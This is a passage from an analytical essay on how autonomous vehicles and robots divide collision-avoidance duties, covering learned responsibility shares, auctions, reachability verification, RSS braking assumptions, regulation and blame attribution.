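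Each agent believes in a division that satisfies Cosner and colleagues' condition, with a shift of −1 for itself and +1 for the other agent, which add up to zero. But both agents act on a shift of −1, so the actual total is −2. The condition has to hold for the shares that the agents actually follow, and neither agent can check this by looking only at its own share. Adalat and colleagues' agents face the same problem if they follow different certified contracts.

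A mismatch in the other direction is safe but wasteful. If each agent believes that it must make three quarters of the correction, together they contribute 3 + 3 = 6 units when only 4 are needed. A designer who is unsure what others will do can therefore choose a larger share to be safe, but the car will then often brake or swerve more than it needs to. If each agent allows for the other doing nothing, each makes the whole correction and they gain nothing by dividing it.

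### Inferring shares from human drivers

Human drivers divide the work of avoiding a collision without discussing it, so researchers have tried to estimate each driver's share from recordings. Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network on driving recordings from Boston's Seaport district, part of the nuScenes dataset. The network takes an image of the road layout and the relative positions and speeds of two cars, and it outputs a shift for one of them.

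Training relies on the assumption that every recorded driver obeyed the inequality for some shift. Many shifts would fit what the drivers did, because a driver may slow down to avoid another car or simply because she wants to. Cosner and colleagues choose the largest shifts that still permit the recorded actions, because these make the recorded actions more probable among all permissible actions.

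The resulting shifts look sensible, giving more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front, and more to a car waiting at a junction than to one already crossing. Cosner and colleagues then used the shifts in a safety filter, which changes a car's intended control only as much as the inequality requires. They took a program that imitates human driving, made it reckless by adding 1 m/s² to its acceleration, and ran it in 120 simulated 10-second scenes. They compared the learned shares with equal shares and with a filter that assumes worst-case behavior by other cars.

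| Measure | Worst case | Equal shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations in human driving data | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (higher is better) | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

The first row suggests that people do not drive as if others might do their worst. In simulation, the learned shares were as safe as the worst-case filter and let the car travel further. But if the percentages in the second row are of whole runs, they correspond to one, three and one of the 120 runs, too few to show that learned shares are safer than equal ones. The filter could also relax the inequality when no control satisfied it, so the theorem doesn't cover every moment of these runs.

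Remy and colleagues used recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. No traffic rule determines who goes first. In runs where a faster car came from behind and overtook, the model gave most of the responsibility to the slower car. It learned a similar pattern from the whole dataset, in which faster cars coming from behind tended to overtake.

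The model failed when both cars started side by side at the same speed. Sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other did, and the model learned equal shares for every relative position and speed. Equal shares describe such encounters poorly if one driver usually makes most of the correction.

In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) therefore predict a range of possible shares with a probability for each. They first tested this on artificial data about two agents in a corridor. One agent had a weight of about 0.8 and the other about 0.2, and each was equally likely to have the larger weight. The model recovered both possibilities instead of averaging them.

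They then trained it on five minutes of traffic at one junction from INTERACTION, a dataset of drone recordings. This gave about 30,000 data points, of which they kept 20% for testing. Nobody knows the drivers' true shares, so they tested the model by using its shares to predict where the cars would be over the next second. They counted a prediction as a miss if it was off by more than 1 metre at any point.

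Five versions of the model had average errors of 0.178 to 0.221 metres and miss rates of 8.74% to 10.1%. Assuming that every car only tried to reach 10 m/s gave an average error of 0.406 metres and a miss rate of 49.3%. A similar network that predicted the controls directly, without shares, did best, with an average error of 0.140 metres and a miss rate of 1.27%. Remy and colleagues expected this because that network is less restricted. They want to understand interactions more than to predict them.

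But accurate predictions don't show that the shares are right. The two versions with the lowest average errors gave every car the same share in every situation. Most cars in the recordings travelled at a constant speed, so equal shares predicted their motion well. Another version gave more informative results. In one scene, a red car waited for a blue one to cross while a green car arrived last. At first the model did not clearly assign more responsibility to either the red or the green car, but it later assigned more to the green car, which matches the order of arrival.

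Both models by Remy and colleagues also depend on what the researchers assume drivers want. For the junction, they assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 m/s, so a driver who stopped to let a passenger out would appear to be making a large sacrifice for the other drivers.

### Whether a description can serve as a duty

There is good reason for an automated car to divide the duty the way people already do. The safety condition concerns agents' actual behaviour, and human drivers won't change their habits to match the car's formula. A car that yields where people expect it to is less likely to cause a mismatch.

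But a description of what drivers did includes their bad habits. If slower drivers usually make way when somebody rushes up from behind, a model trained on this behavior will give the slower car more of the work of avoiding a collision. Turning this into a duty would reward the people who rush. The training method of Cosner and colleagues has a similar weakness because it assumes every recorded driver did enough, so a careless driver's actions count as evidence that the duty in that situation was small.

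Observed shares may also total too little for the guarantee to hold. If two drivers came too close because neither did enough, the shifts that accurately describe their behaviour add up to less than zero. Cosner and colleagues penalise such totals during training, but the proof requires that they never occur in any state, and a penalty doesn't ensure that.

Designers can avoid much of this by using the data only to estimate how much of the correction others will make, and having their own car make the rest. The estimate has to capture how little others sometimes do, not just the average. Suppose the joint correction needed is 4 units, and other drivers make 80% of it in half of all encounters and 20% in the other half. A car that plans for the average contributes 2 units, so when the other driver contributes only 0.8, the total is 2.8 instead of 4. If the car plans for the lower figure, it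 contributes 3.2 units, which is enough in both cases. The probabilistic model is more useful here than its predecessor because it can represent the lower figure. The guarantee still fails if another driver does less than the data suggested, and drivers who learn that automated cars always make up the difference may start to do less.

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) asks which shares would be best for the group, rather than which shares people use. In its example, two delivery robots meet at a corridor, and one carries an urgent package. Either could wait, but less is lost if the robot without the urgent package does. The method divides a common penalty for unsafe or costly behaviour among reinforcement learners. The total penalty rises while the group exceeds its budget. The method regularly tries out a few training steps under the current shares, then adjusts the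 shares to increase the agents' total reward.

Cao and colleagues prove, for a class of well-behaved games, that changing the agents' shares of the penalty can change total welfare while the shared cost stays exactly at its budget. In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, learned shares raised average welfare by up to 29% compared with equal penalties and with a separate penalty rate for each agent. These results come from three training runs per task, or six for the driving task. The budget limits expected cost over a whole run, so a collision can still happen at any step. A larger share of the penalty gives an agent more reason to yield, but does not require it to make any specific part of the correction.

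### Auctions for avoidance effort

Agents that can communicate don't have to guess each other's shares of the duty. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), agents hold an auction whenever two of them may get too close. Each of the two bids an estimate of the squared change in acceleration it would need to prevent the collision. The lower bidder takes on the whole constraint for that pair, without payment. An agent that would exceed its own acceleration limit bids infinity. If both bid infinity, both enforce the constraint for the time being.

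Dividing the duty to avoid a collision is meant to save effort and computation. In a crowd, each agent would otherwise have to satisfy a constraint for every neighbour, and these constraints can conflict. The method's coverage condition requires at least one agent in each pair to enforce the constraint. Three agents can meet this condition if the first is responsible for avoiding the second, the second for avoiding the third, and the third for avoiding the first.

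Coverage does not make a pair safe on its own, because the responsible agent must assume something about the other. Autenrieb and Spiller offer two assumptions. If the agents can communicate, each expects the other to accelerate away equally hard. If they can't, each expects the other not to accelerate at all. The first assumption would be dangerous if an agent kept it after winning the auction. If a 4-unit correction were needed, the agent would make 2 units and leave the other 2 to a neighbour that the auction had released from the duty. The second assumption is safer but can fail, for example if the neighbour swerves towards the agent to avoid a third agent.

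Autenrieb and Spiller simulated 3, 8 and 20 agents in an area of 6 by 6 metres and report that the agents kept a safe distance, but they give no safety theorem for the auction. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the auction with a central calculation that finds the optimal assignment, and states a safety theorem for this method. The theorem assumes that every agent always has a control that satisfies the constraints assigned to it, and that every neighbour helps at least as much as the responsible agent estimated.

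The 2025 auction also relies on honest bids. An agent that exaggerates its cost leaves the work to its neighbours, and one that always bids infinity has to act only when its neighbour can't. This may be acceptable in a team with one owner. For agents with different owners, *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) presents an auction with payments.

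Their method first computes the safety deficit *S*, which is how far the agents' preferred controls fall short of the joint barrier inequality. If *S* is positive, the agents involved bid for "avoidance credit", the right to keep to their course. There is one unit of credit in total, and agent *i* receives a part *c*ᵢ of it. It must then contribute

*Δ*ᵢ = (1 − *c*ᵢ)*S* / ((1 − *c*₁) + … + (1 − *c*_N))

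where the sum covers all agents in the auction. For example, if *S* is 4 and two agents receive credits of 0.75 and 0.25, the first contributes 1 unit and the second 3. The contributions always add up to *S*, so agents that use the same auction result can't have mismatched shares. As the deficit changes, they keep their credits and recalculate their contributions.

The formula also limits how unequal the division can be. Its denominator equals *N* − 1, so an agent contributes at most *S*/(*N* − 1), which happens when it has no credit. With two agents, one can make the whole correction, but with four, no agent makes more than a third of it, even if one could easily make all of it.

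Each bid states a price per unit of credit and a maximum quantity. The auction fills the bids with the highest prices first, and each winner pays the value that the others lose because it took part, calculated from their bids. Suppose one robot offers 5 per unit for up to 0.7 units, and another offers 3 per unit for up to the full unit. The first gets 0.7 and the second 0.3. Without the first robot, the second would have received 0.7 more, which it values at 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the first pays 2.1. A robot that understates its price cannot get the same credit for less, and it may lose credit that was worth more to it than the payment.

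Corbin and colleagues take the main results about the auction from earlier work on dividing resources such as network bandwidth. The results assume that more credit is always worth more to an agent, that each extra bit is worth less than the one before, and that each agent tries to maximise the value of its credit minus its payment. Under these assumptions, repeated bidding settles on a single outcome, which maximises the total value of the credit. Each agent does best by bidding its true value, and it never has to reveal how much it would value every possible amount. Safety comes from the barrier inequality, so the group stays safe if every agent delivers its *Δ*ᵢ at all times, whether or not the bids were honest.

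They tested the method on four small robots that moved at a constant speed and could only steer. Robot 1 met the other three one after another. The designers made each robot value credit eight times as much after every encounter, so robot 1 received 50%, 71% and then 92% of the credit. Its total corrective turning fell from 5.20 radians under an ordinary joint filter to 3.40. The total for all four robots hardly changed, at 10.70 and 10.66 radians, and they kept a safe distance under both methods. But the turning by robot 4, which met robot 1 last, rose from 2.18 to 3.46 radians, the most of any robot. The test is weak evidence of how competing companies would bid, because it covered a single scenario and the designers chose the valuations.

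Corbin and colleagues leave two practical problems to future work. The robots bid at the start of a conflict, before they know how much total effort it will take, and the method doesn't guarantee that a robot can physically make its assigned correction. Even if it can, the auction rewards only honest bidding and doesn't penalize a robot that loses and keeps its course anyway. In the example with a deficit of 4 units, the robot assigned 3 could do this, leaving the pair 3 units short.

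## How much a car may assume about other road users

An auction for avoidance effort fails if the loser keeps its course, and learned shares of that effort fail if a driver does less than earlier drivers did. To avoid depending on either, a designer can have the car work out everything other road users could do and stay clear of all of it.

### Planning for everything others could do

Althoff and Dolan (2014) describe such a method in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* and report test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. For each future moment, the car computes every position that other road users could occupy, allowing for sensor noise and other uncertainty. A plan is safe if the car will never occupy space that another road user could occupy at the same moment.

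Suppose a car's tyres can change its velocity by at most 8 m/s² in any direction. After *t* seconds, the car must be within 4*t*² metres of the point it would have reached at constant velocity, a distance of 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. A motorway lane is less than 4 metres wide, so a car in the next lane could physically be in yours within a second. With traffic on both sides, every plan would at some point put your car where another car could be at the same moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example of a surrounded car to argue that absolute safety is impossible.

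The planner therefore has to rely on traffic law to limit what it assumes others might do. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) aims for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The car can then ignore the possibility of a driver in the next lane swerving into it without looking. But it must still allow for the car ahead braking as hard as it can, because a driver may lawfully do that when a child runs into the road.

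A planner of this kind also always keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready, such as braking to a stop in its lane:

1. The car starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre that it has already checked against everything others could do.
2. The planner proposes the next stretch of driving, and the car looks for a new fail-safe manoeuvre that could follow it.
3. If both pass the check, the car drives the new stretch and keeps the new manoeuvre in reserve.
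4. If either fails, or if the check takes too long, the car carries out the old manoeuvre.

By induction, the car can always reach a safe stop, as long as other road users stay within the sets it computed. The proof relies only on the check, as with the monitor that Hasuo recommends, so the software that proposes how to drive can include a learned policy.

The case for this approach is strong. Regulators don't have to decide how hard the car ahead is likely to brake. The proof still holds if drivers change their habits, as long as the new habits are legal. The car also checks each situation as it arises. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles with Safety Guarantees* that engineers could never verify enough situations in advance, even if they grouped similar ones together.

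The main technical difficulty is speed, since every additional road user adds to the computation. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff have the car start with a coarse, cautious prediction and refine it if there is time. Pek gives three reasons why existing methods were not ready for the road. They were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, they could not rule out the car causing a collision over an unlimited time, and many offered no alternative when a plan failed the check. The 2020 method addresses the third problem with its fallback solutions.

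Legal safety still depends on how other drivers behave, because it assumes that they don't run red lights. RSS and legal safety exclude different behaviour, but both exclude some that is physically possible. Hasuo mentions a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly, which it would not be sensible to plan for.

### What the extra caution costs

The RSS safe-distance formula shows how much extra distance one part of this caution requires. In the earlier example with both cars at 20 m/s, a rear car that allows for the front car stopping instantly needs a gap of 81.5 metres instead of 56.5, or 44% more. Cars do sometimes stop almost instantly, for example when they hit a stationary lorry.

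If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, 1,600 cars an hour could pass along the lane with two-second gaps, about 1,170 with the 56.5-metre gaps given by the sample RSS values, and about 830 with gaps of 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that so much caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic. In this example, it would let 29% fewer cars through than the sample RSS values, which is a serious loss on a busy road, but traffic would still keep moving.

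A car can also cut much of that distance by reacting faster. With a response time of 0.3 seconds instead of 1 second, it needs 59.1 metres behind a car that may stop instantly. If it also commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 41.5 metres, which is close to the two-second gap, but the braking is harsher for its passengers and for whoever is behind. A designer of automated vehicles can therefore assume much less about the car in front than the standard example suggests.

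Mobileye's reply is more convincing where road users are hidden. Its paper *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes a car driving past a row of parked cars. A child might run out from behind them at 10 km/h, and the car's camera can't detect the child until the car is within 0.3 metres of the child's path. If the child might not stop in time, the car must be able to stop within that distance, so it would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even 5 metres to the side of the parked cars.

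Mobileye puts the running child's stopping distance at about 15 metres. With the half-second delay and 2 m/s² acceleration and braking that Mobileye uses for pedestrians, the formula gives only 5.2 metres. The conclusion still holds, but narrowly, because the car is 5 metres away. A car that planned for every possible child would have to drive very slowly on every residential street, and no improvement in reaction time would make much difference.

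Too much caution can also create risks. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports one respondent's warning that human drivers may behave more aggressively around an automated car that seems too timid. If a car leaves a gap of 81.5 metres, other drivers may also move into it, and each time they do, the car has to fall back again.

Regulators have started to limit caution as well. The draft UN regulation on automated driving includes a clause about unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the UK proposed guidance in April 2026 clarifying that normal interaction, such as joining a motorway from a slip road when others have to adjust their speed, does not violate the clause. This is the same idea as Mobileye's "useful" driving policy, and a planner that waited until nobody could possibly be affected might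 not count as useful.

### How hard the car ahead can brake

The 56.5-metre gap is only as reliable as the assumed braking limit of 8 m/s². In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Weast, who worked on standards for Intel and Mobileye, asks what the limit should be and calculates the average braking of six production cars from their published stopping distances. The table adds the gap the RSS formula requires behind each car at 20 m/s, with the other values unchanged.

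| Car ahead | Braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the example | 8.00 | 56.5 |
| 1996 Honda Civic | 8.19 | 57.1 |
| 2015 Ford F150 | 8.84 | 58.9 |
| 2016 Jeep Cherokee | 9.67 | 60.8 |
| 2016 Mazda CX5 | 10.17 | 61.8 |
| 2018 Corvette | 12.45 | 65.4 |
| 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 | 12.57 | 65.6 |
| Instant stop | No limit | 81.5 |

All six cars can brake harder than the example's limit of 8 m/s², including the 22-year-old design at the top of the list. A driver who made an emergency stop in any of them, perhaps to save somebody's life, would break the front car's obligation. The rear car could cover all six by leaving another 9.1 metres, much less than it would need to plan for an instant stop. Six cars are not a representative sample of the world's traffic, but they show that the limit describes how hard drivers usually brake rather than how hard their cars can brake.

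The safe gap depends on the road surface as well as the cars. On a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car can brake at only about 2.9 m/s². If both cars are on this surface, the formula gives a gap of 35.3 metres, less than on a dry road, because the front car also takes longer to stop. The dangerous case is when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry patch while the rear car is still on the slippery part, because the rear car then needs a gap of 78.2 metres. Choosing the right gap would require knowing the friction under both cars before either brakes.

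Hills have a similar but smaller effect. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 m/s². If both cars apply their brakes as they would on a flat road, the rear car slows at 3 m/s² and the front car at 7 m/s², and the required gap grows from 56.5 to 73.1 metres. The rear car can usually compensate by braking harder, but on a slippery slope it may already be braking as hard as it can.

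The rear car also has to measure the speeds and the gap. If it measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 19, it leaves 2.4 metres too little. If it overestimates the gap, the real gap is too short by the same amount. These errors are each small compared with 56.5 metres, but they can occur together, and the proof doesn't cover a car that relies on wrong measurements.

### Whether people drive within the limits

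Recordings of traffic can help show whether drivers ahead stay within the limits that a following car relies on under RSS, and whether drivers keep the distances that RSS requires. These are separate questions, because a driver who tailgates may never brake hard, and a careful driver who leaves 80 metres may have to make an emergency stop.

How many drivers fail to keep the required distance depends heavily on the chosen parameter values. At 20 m/s, a driver who keeps a two-second gap breaks the rule if the assumed response time is 1 second but complies if it is 0.3 seconds. A researcher could therefore use the same recordings to report either that most normal driving is unsafe or that most of it is safe.

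In the Boston recordings that Cosner and colleagues used, people driving normally violated a worst-case limit in about 44% of the data, so a violation doesn't show that a driver was wrong to rely on others.

How well the proof protects the rear car depends on how often the car ahead brakes harder than *B* while being followed at close to the minimum distance. If a regulator set *B* at the level that 99% of hard stops stay below, the rear car would still be unprotected in the hardest 1%, which are likely to include many of the stops drivers make in response to serious danger ahead. Ordinary driving is therefore a poor guide to setting *B*, because it includes so few of these emergencies.

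### IEEE 2846 and the regulators

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to settle these numbers. So far, the closest thing to an agreed list of assumptions is IEEE 2846-2022, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. For each of a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. It applies to any such model, not just RSS.

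In the car-following example, a developer would have to consider that the car ahead may brake, and how hard. The standard mainly lists what to consider rather than giving values. IEEE published separate guidance, IEEE 3321, on how to choose values or ranges, decide which assumptions apply in a given scene, and update them as the scene changes. The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the whole system is safe, so a car could still crash even if its developer considered every assumption on the list and chose a cautious value for each.

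IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and IEEE planned to issue the formal version over the summer. IEEE 3321 came out in April 2025. The working group's eight active voting members included Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attended occasionally as observers, so the companies that will have to make the assumptions also decide which ones to list.

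Governments have since adopted rules that take a different approach. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft of a parallel global technical regulation, notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

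IEEE 2846 could still be useful as evidence in a safety case, since a manufacturer has to justify what its car assumes. But there is little sign that regulators rely on it directly. The ten draft safety principles in *Automated vehicles*, which the UK will use to decide whether self-driving cars may go on the road, do not refer to the standard or give any braking limits. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, withdrew a January 2025 proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and, in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, asked for public comments on the UN draft.

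The UK principles state both sides of a contract in words. A self-driving car should anticipate hazards and behave in a way that other road users understand. The principles also require any human driving data used for comparison to represent drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Such data is sensible for deciding how well an automated car should drive, but a designer who also used it to decide what the car may assume about others would leave out the drivers the car most needs to prepare for.

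### Whether a blameless car is a safe one

Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), wrote in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that critics misunderstood RSS when they saw it as a way for manufacturers to escape liability. He argued that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame. RSS requires a car with priority to yield where it can. It also lets a car break a traffic law to escape a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, as long as it doesn't cause another accident.

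Mobileye's analysis of crash scenarios also requires a "minimal evasive effort" from a car that has done nothing wrong. If another car cuts in too closely, the car behind should brake moderately so that the danger does not last. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s and the car that cuts in ends up 10 metres ahead. If the car behind immediately brakes at 2 m/s² and the car in front holds its speed, the gap becomes safe again after about 3.2 seconds. At 4 m/s² it takes about 1.8 seconds. If the car in front braked hard during that time, the car behind could hit it but would not be responsible under RSS. The time at risk depends on what counts as moderate braking, so two equally blameless cars can differ in how safe they are.

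The rule for hidden pedestrians separates fault from safety more sharply. Mobileye does not hold a car responsible for hitting someone who emerges from behind an obstacle if the car was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the pedestrian came into view, and then braked. The car's average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision must also have been lower than the pedestrian's. A car that met the other conditions and averaged 2.5 m/s would be blameless if it hit a child who was running at 2.8 m/s. Mobileye argues that the damage should not be severe at such speeds. That may often be true, but the proof does not cover injuries.

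RSS also forbids a car to avoid one accident by causing a milder one. For example, a car may not scrape an occupied car beside it, even if that is the only way to avoid a head-on crash. Shashua defends the ban by arguing that severity is subjective and that the car may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other vehicle. He adds that society could choose to allow such manoeuvres and blame whoever started the chain of events for everything. Under the draft UK principles, cars should minimise potential harm when a risk arises, which may sometimes require a manoeuvre that RSS forbids.

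Shashua challenged critics to find an accident where RSS assigns blame in a way that contradicts common sense. He said Mobileye had found none among the 37 scenarios into which NHTSA had sorted about 6 million crashes. These scenarios account for 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes, according to a typology based on 2004 data. Mobileye's published analysis covers only about 14 scenarios. It leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects because they do not involve a second road user.

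The analysis also tests only whether the verdicts look right to Mobileye. Mobileye concedes that if a car pulls out in front of another that has priority and enough room to stop, RSS may blame only the car with priority, although most people would put some blame on the driver who pulled out. It replies that the model will never clear Mobileye's own car where human judgement would blame it. That is a reasonable way to build a cautious car, but the 99.4% doesn't measure how many crashes such a car would prevent. To measure that, researchers would have to reconstruct individual crashes and replace one of the drivers with a car that follows RSS.

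According to *Automated vehicles*, the UK's Law Commissions consulted on three possible safety standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer than the average driver. The second, which is based on fault, is close to the RSS guarantee, but the government chose the first. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the safety principles to aim for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated cars. A fleet that never broke a rule but was often hit from behind because it braked unexpectedly could fail this requirement while meeting a standard based on fault.

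Crash records could show how common such collisions are if they separated crashes by fault and by what the automated car did beforehand. The best-known figures are from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The UK consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research covering 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The research found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than would be expected from human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The consultation doesn't divide these figures by fault. But they are better evidence about safety than a count of only the crashes Waymo caused, because they include injuries no matter who broke a rule.

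### Proof against miles driven

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a formal model partly because they thought no company could drive far enough to show that its cars were safe. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours, and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times better, or one per billion hours. A billion hours is 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. The company would have to drive that distance again after any change to the planning software.

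If anything, this arithmetic understates how much testing is needed. A car that averages exactly one fatal accident per billion hours still has about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than the target, a company would need about three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a fatal accident. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are about 1.9 million hours at the same average speed. Even with no fatal accidents over that distance, Waymo could not distinguish a car that meets the target from one with a fatal accident rate a hundred times higher.

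But the argument depends on a target that regulators have not adopted. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as the human drivers in the 2017 paper, a company would need about 90 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet can drive that far, and a company can measure safety much sooner by counting less serious crashes, because they are more common. A second study that *Automated vehicles* cites used data supplied by Waymo and found, over 25.3 million miles, 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

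These records strongly suggest that miles driven can provide useful evidence, but they have limits, some of which the UK consultation points out. They come from one operator in American cities and may not carry over to other companies or to British roads. They compare Waymo's cars mainly with the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while the UK standard is a careful and competent driver. A lower injury rate does not prove that the death rate is lower by the same proportion, since the rarest crashes may have different causes. The software has presumably changed many times over those miles, so the average may not describe the version now on the road.

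The UK government rejected a numerical target for similar reasons. It expects early British fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and it must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before crash figures are available. It proposes to judge behaviour before authorisation and to monitor the results every year. Simulation can supply some of the missing miles, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that it can supply enough. A new driving policy might, once in a hundred million cases, do something so odd that it confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. A simulator that matched reality perfectly for the old policy may not reproduce the drivers' reaction.

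The same difficulty affects the proof, because somebody has to check that its assumptions are true. Suppose drivers brake harder than *B* in front of an automated car once every thousand hours, and one in ten thousand of these events kills someone. That is one death per ten million hours, a hundred times the 2017 target, even if the proof has no errors. Shashua's claimed 1,000-fold improvement would not include these deaths, because it refers to collisions that the automated car causes.

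A fleet can collect enough data to answer part of this question fairly quickly. In 100,000 hours of driving, it would meet about a hundred such events, enough to estimate roughly how often they happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a similar amount of data, about 100,000 hours of recordings, is enough to validate sensing for the target of one fatality per billion hours, because two independent sensor systems would have to miss the same object. If each missed something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. However, the two rates cannot simply be multiplied if fog or glare affects both systems together, and showing that the systems fail independently also takes data.

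## Who is to blame when a contract is broken

Suppose car 1 is on a main road and car 2 is approaching a stop sign on a side road. Either car could prevent a crash by braking, but neither does, and they collide. An investigator could ask which car failed to respond as RSS prescribes, which car broke its guarantee while its assumption still held, or which car could have prevented the crash by acting differently. These questions can have different answers.

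### Three tests for one crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an agent responsible for an accident if it did not make the proper response. In the example, car 2 should have stopped before the main road, so it is responsible. Car 1 has priority and may drive normally until car 2 fails to respond, but then it must take evasive action if it has a legal way to do so. A manoeuvre is legal if it fits car 1's proper responses to everyone else and stays within the model's limits on acceleration. It must also avoid the collision and end the danger if car 2 carries on as it is. On a clear road, braking meets these conditions, so if car 1 does not brake and the cars collide, both are responsible, and RSS does not rank them. If car 1 could escape only by swerving into an occupied lane, car 2 alone would be responsible.

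Under the contract test, only car 2 is to blame. Car 1 guarantees not to hit anyone, assuming that cars on side roads give way, and car 2 guarantees to give way. Car 2 broke its guarantee before anyone else had done anything wrong. Car 1's assumption was false from then on, so nothing it did afterwards could break its contract. If the designer had added a guarantee that car 1 brakes for cars that fail to give way, both cars would have broken their contracts.

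Under the counterfactual test, both cars caused the crash, because it would not have happened if either had braked. The test doesn't depend on who went wrong first or what the rules were, so it is too broad on its own. The crash also wouldn't have happened if car 1's driver had left home a minute later, so the departure time would count as a cause too. An investigator needs a standard for which alternatives to consider, and a rule of conduct is an obvious choice.

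### When both agents break a rule

*A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (Gössler and Le Métayer, 2015) combines contracts with counterfactuals. The method starts from a log of what each component did and a specification of what it should have done. It finds the components that broke their specifications, then works out what could have happened if some of them had behaved correctly, keeping the parts of the log that their faults did not affect. A breach is a necessary cause if the accident would not have happened without it, and a sufficient cause if the accident would have happened even if every other component had behaved correctly.

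The two cars in the RSS example travel at 20 m/s and need a gap of 56.5 metres. Under their contract, the front car must never brake harder than 8 m/s², and the rear car must start braking within a second. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond. The front car's breach alone would raise the required gap to 61.5 metres, the rear car's alone would raise it to 73.4 metres, and together they raise it to 78.4 metres, so whose breach mattered depends on the gap they started with.

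| Starting gap | Only the front car breaks its promise | Only the rear car does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 65 m | No crash | Crash | Crash |
| 75 m | No crash | No crash | Crash |

At 65 metres, the rear car's late response is a necessary and sufficient cause of the crash. The front car's hard braking did not affect whether they crashed, though it may have made the crash worse. Yet under the contract test only the front car is to blame, because it broke its promise first and so released the rear car from its own. Under a test based only on who broke a rule, such as the one in RSS, both cars are to blame.

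Gössler and Le Métayer's approach is the most convincing here, because it blames a car only if it broke its promise and the breach made a difference. But at 60 metres, either breach would have been enough on its own, so neither is a necessary cause, and an investigator who insisted on necessary causes would blame neither driver.

### A rule-breaker outside the collision

Roohi and colleagues write that a blame rule must spare agents that follow the policy and blame at least one party for every accident. RSS meets the second requirement as long as road users can see each other, because two agents can collide only if at least one failed to respond properly. It may not meet this requirement when one road user is hidden from another.

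Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a case in which a leader swerves around a stationary car at the last moment and its follower hits that car. With the same values as before, suppose the follower is 56.5 metres behind the leader, which is 5 metres long. When the follower first sees the stationary car, the leader is 15 metres from it. The follower then has 76.5 metres to stop in and may need 81.5.

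RSS lets the follower assume that the leader is responding properly, so the follower is not responsible unless it could have swerved safely. The stationary car did nothing wrong either. The leader broke the rules, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether the leader is to blame for a collision between two other cars.

The contract test avoids this difficulty. It identifies the leader, which broke its guarantee to keep a safe distance before anyone else broke theirs, and it does not require the leader to have been in the crash. The counterfactual test also identifies the leader, because the follower would have stopped behind it if the leader had braked in time. But it identifies the follower too, because the follower would have avoided the crash with another 5 metres.

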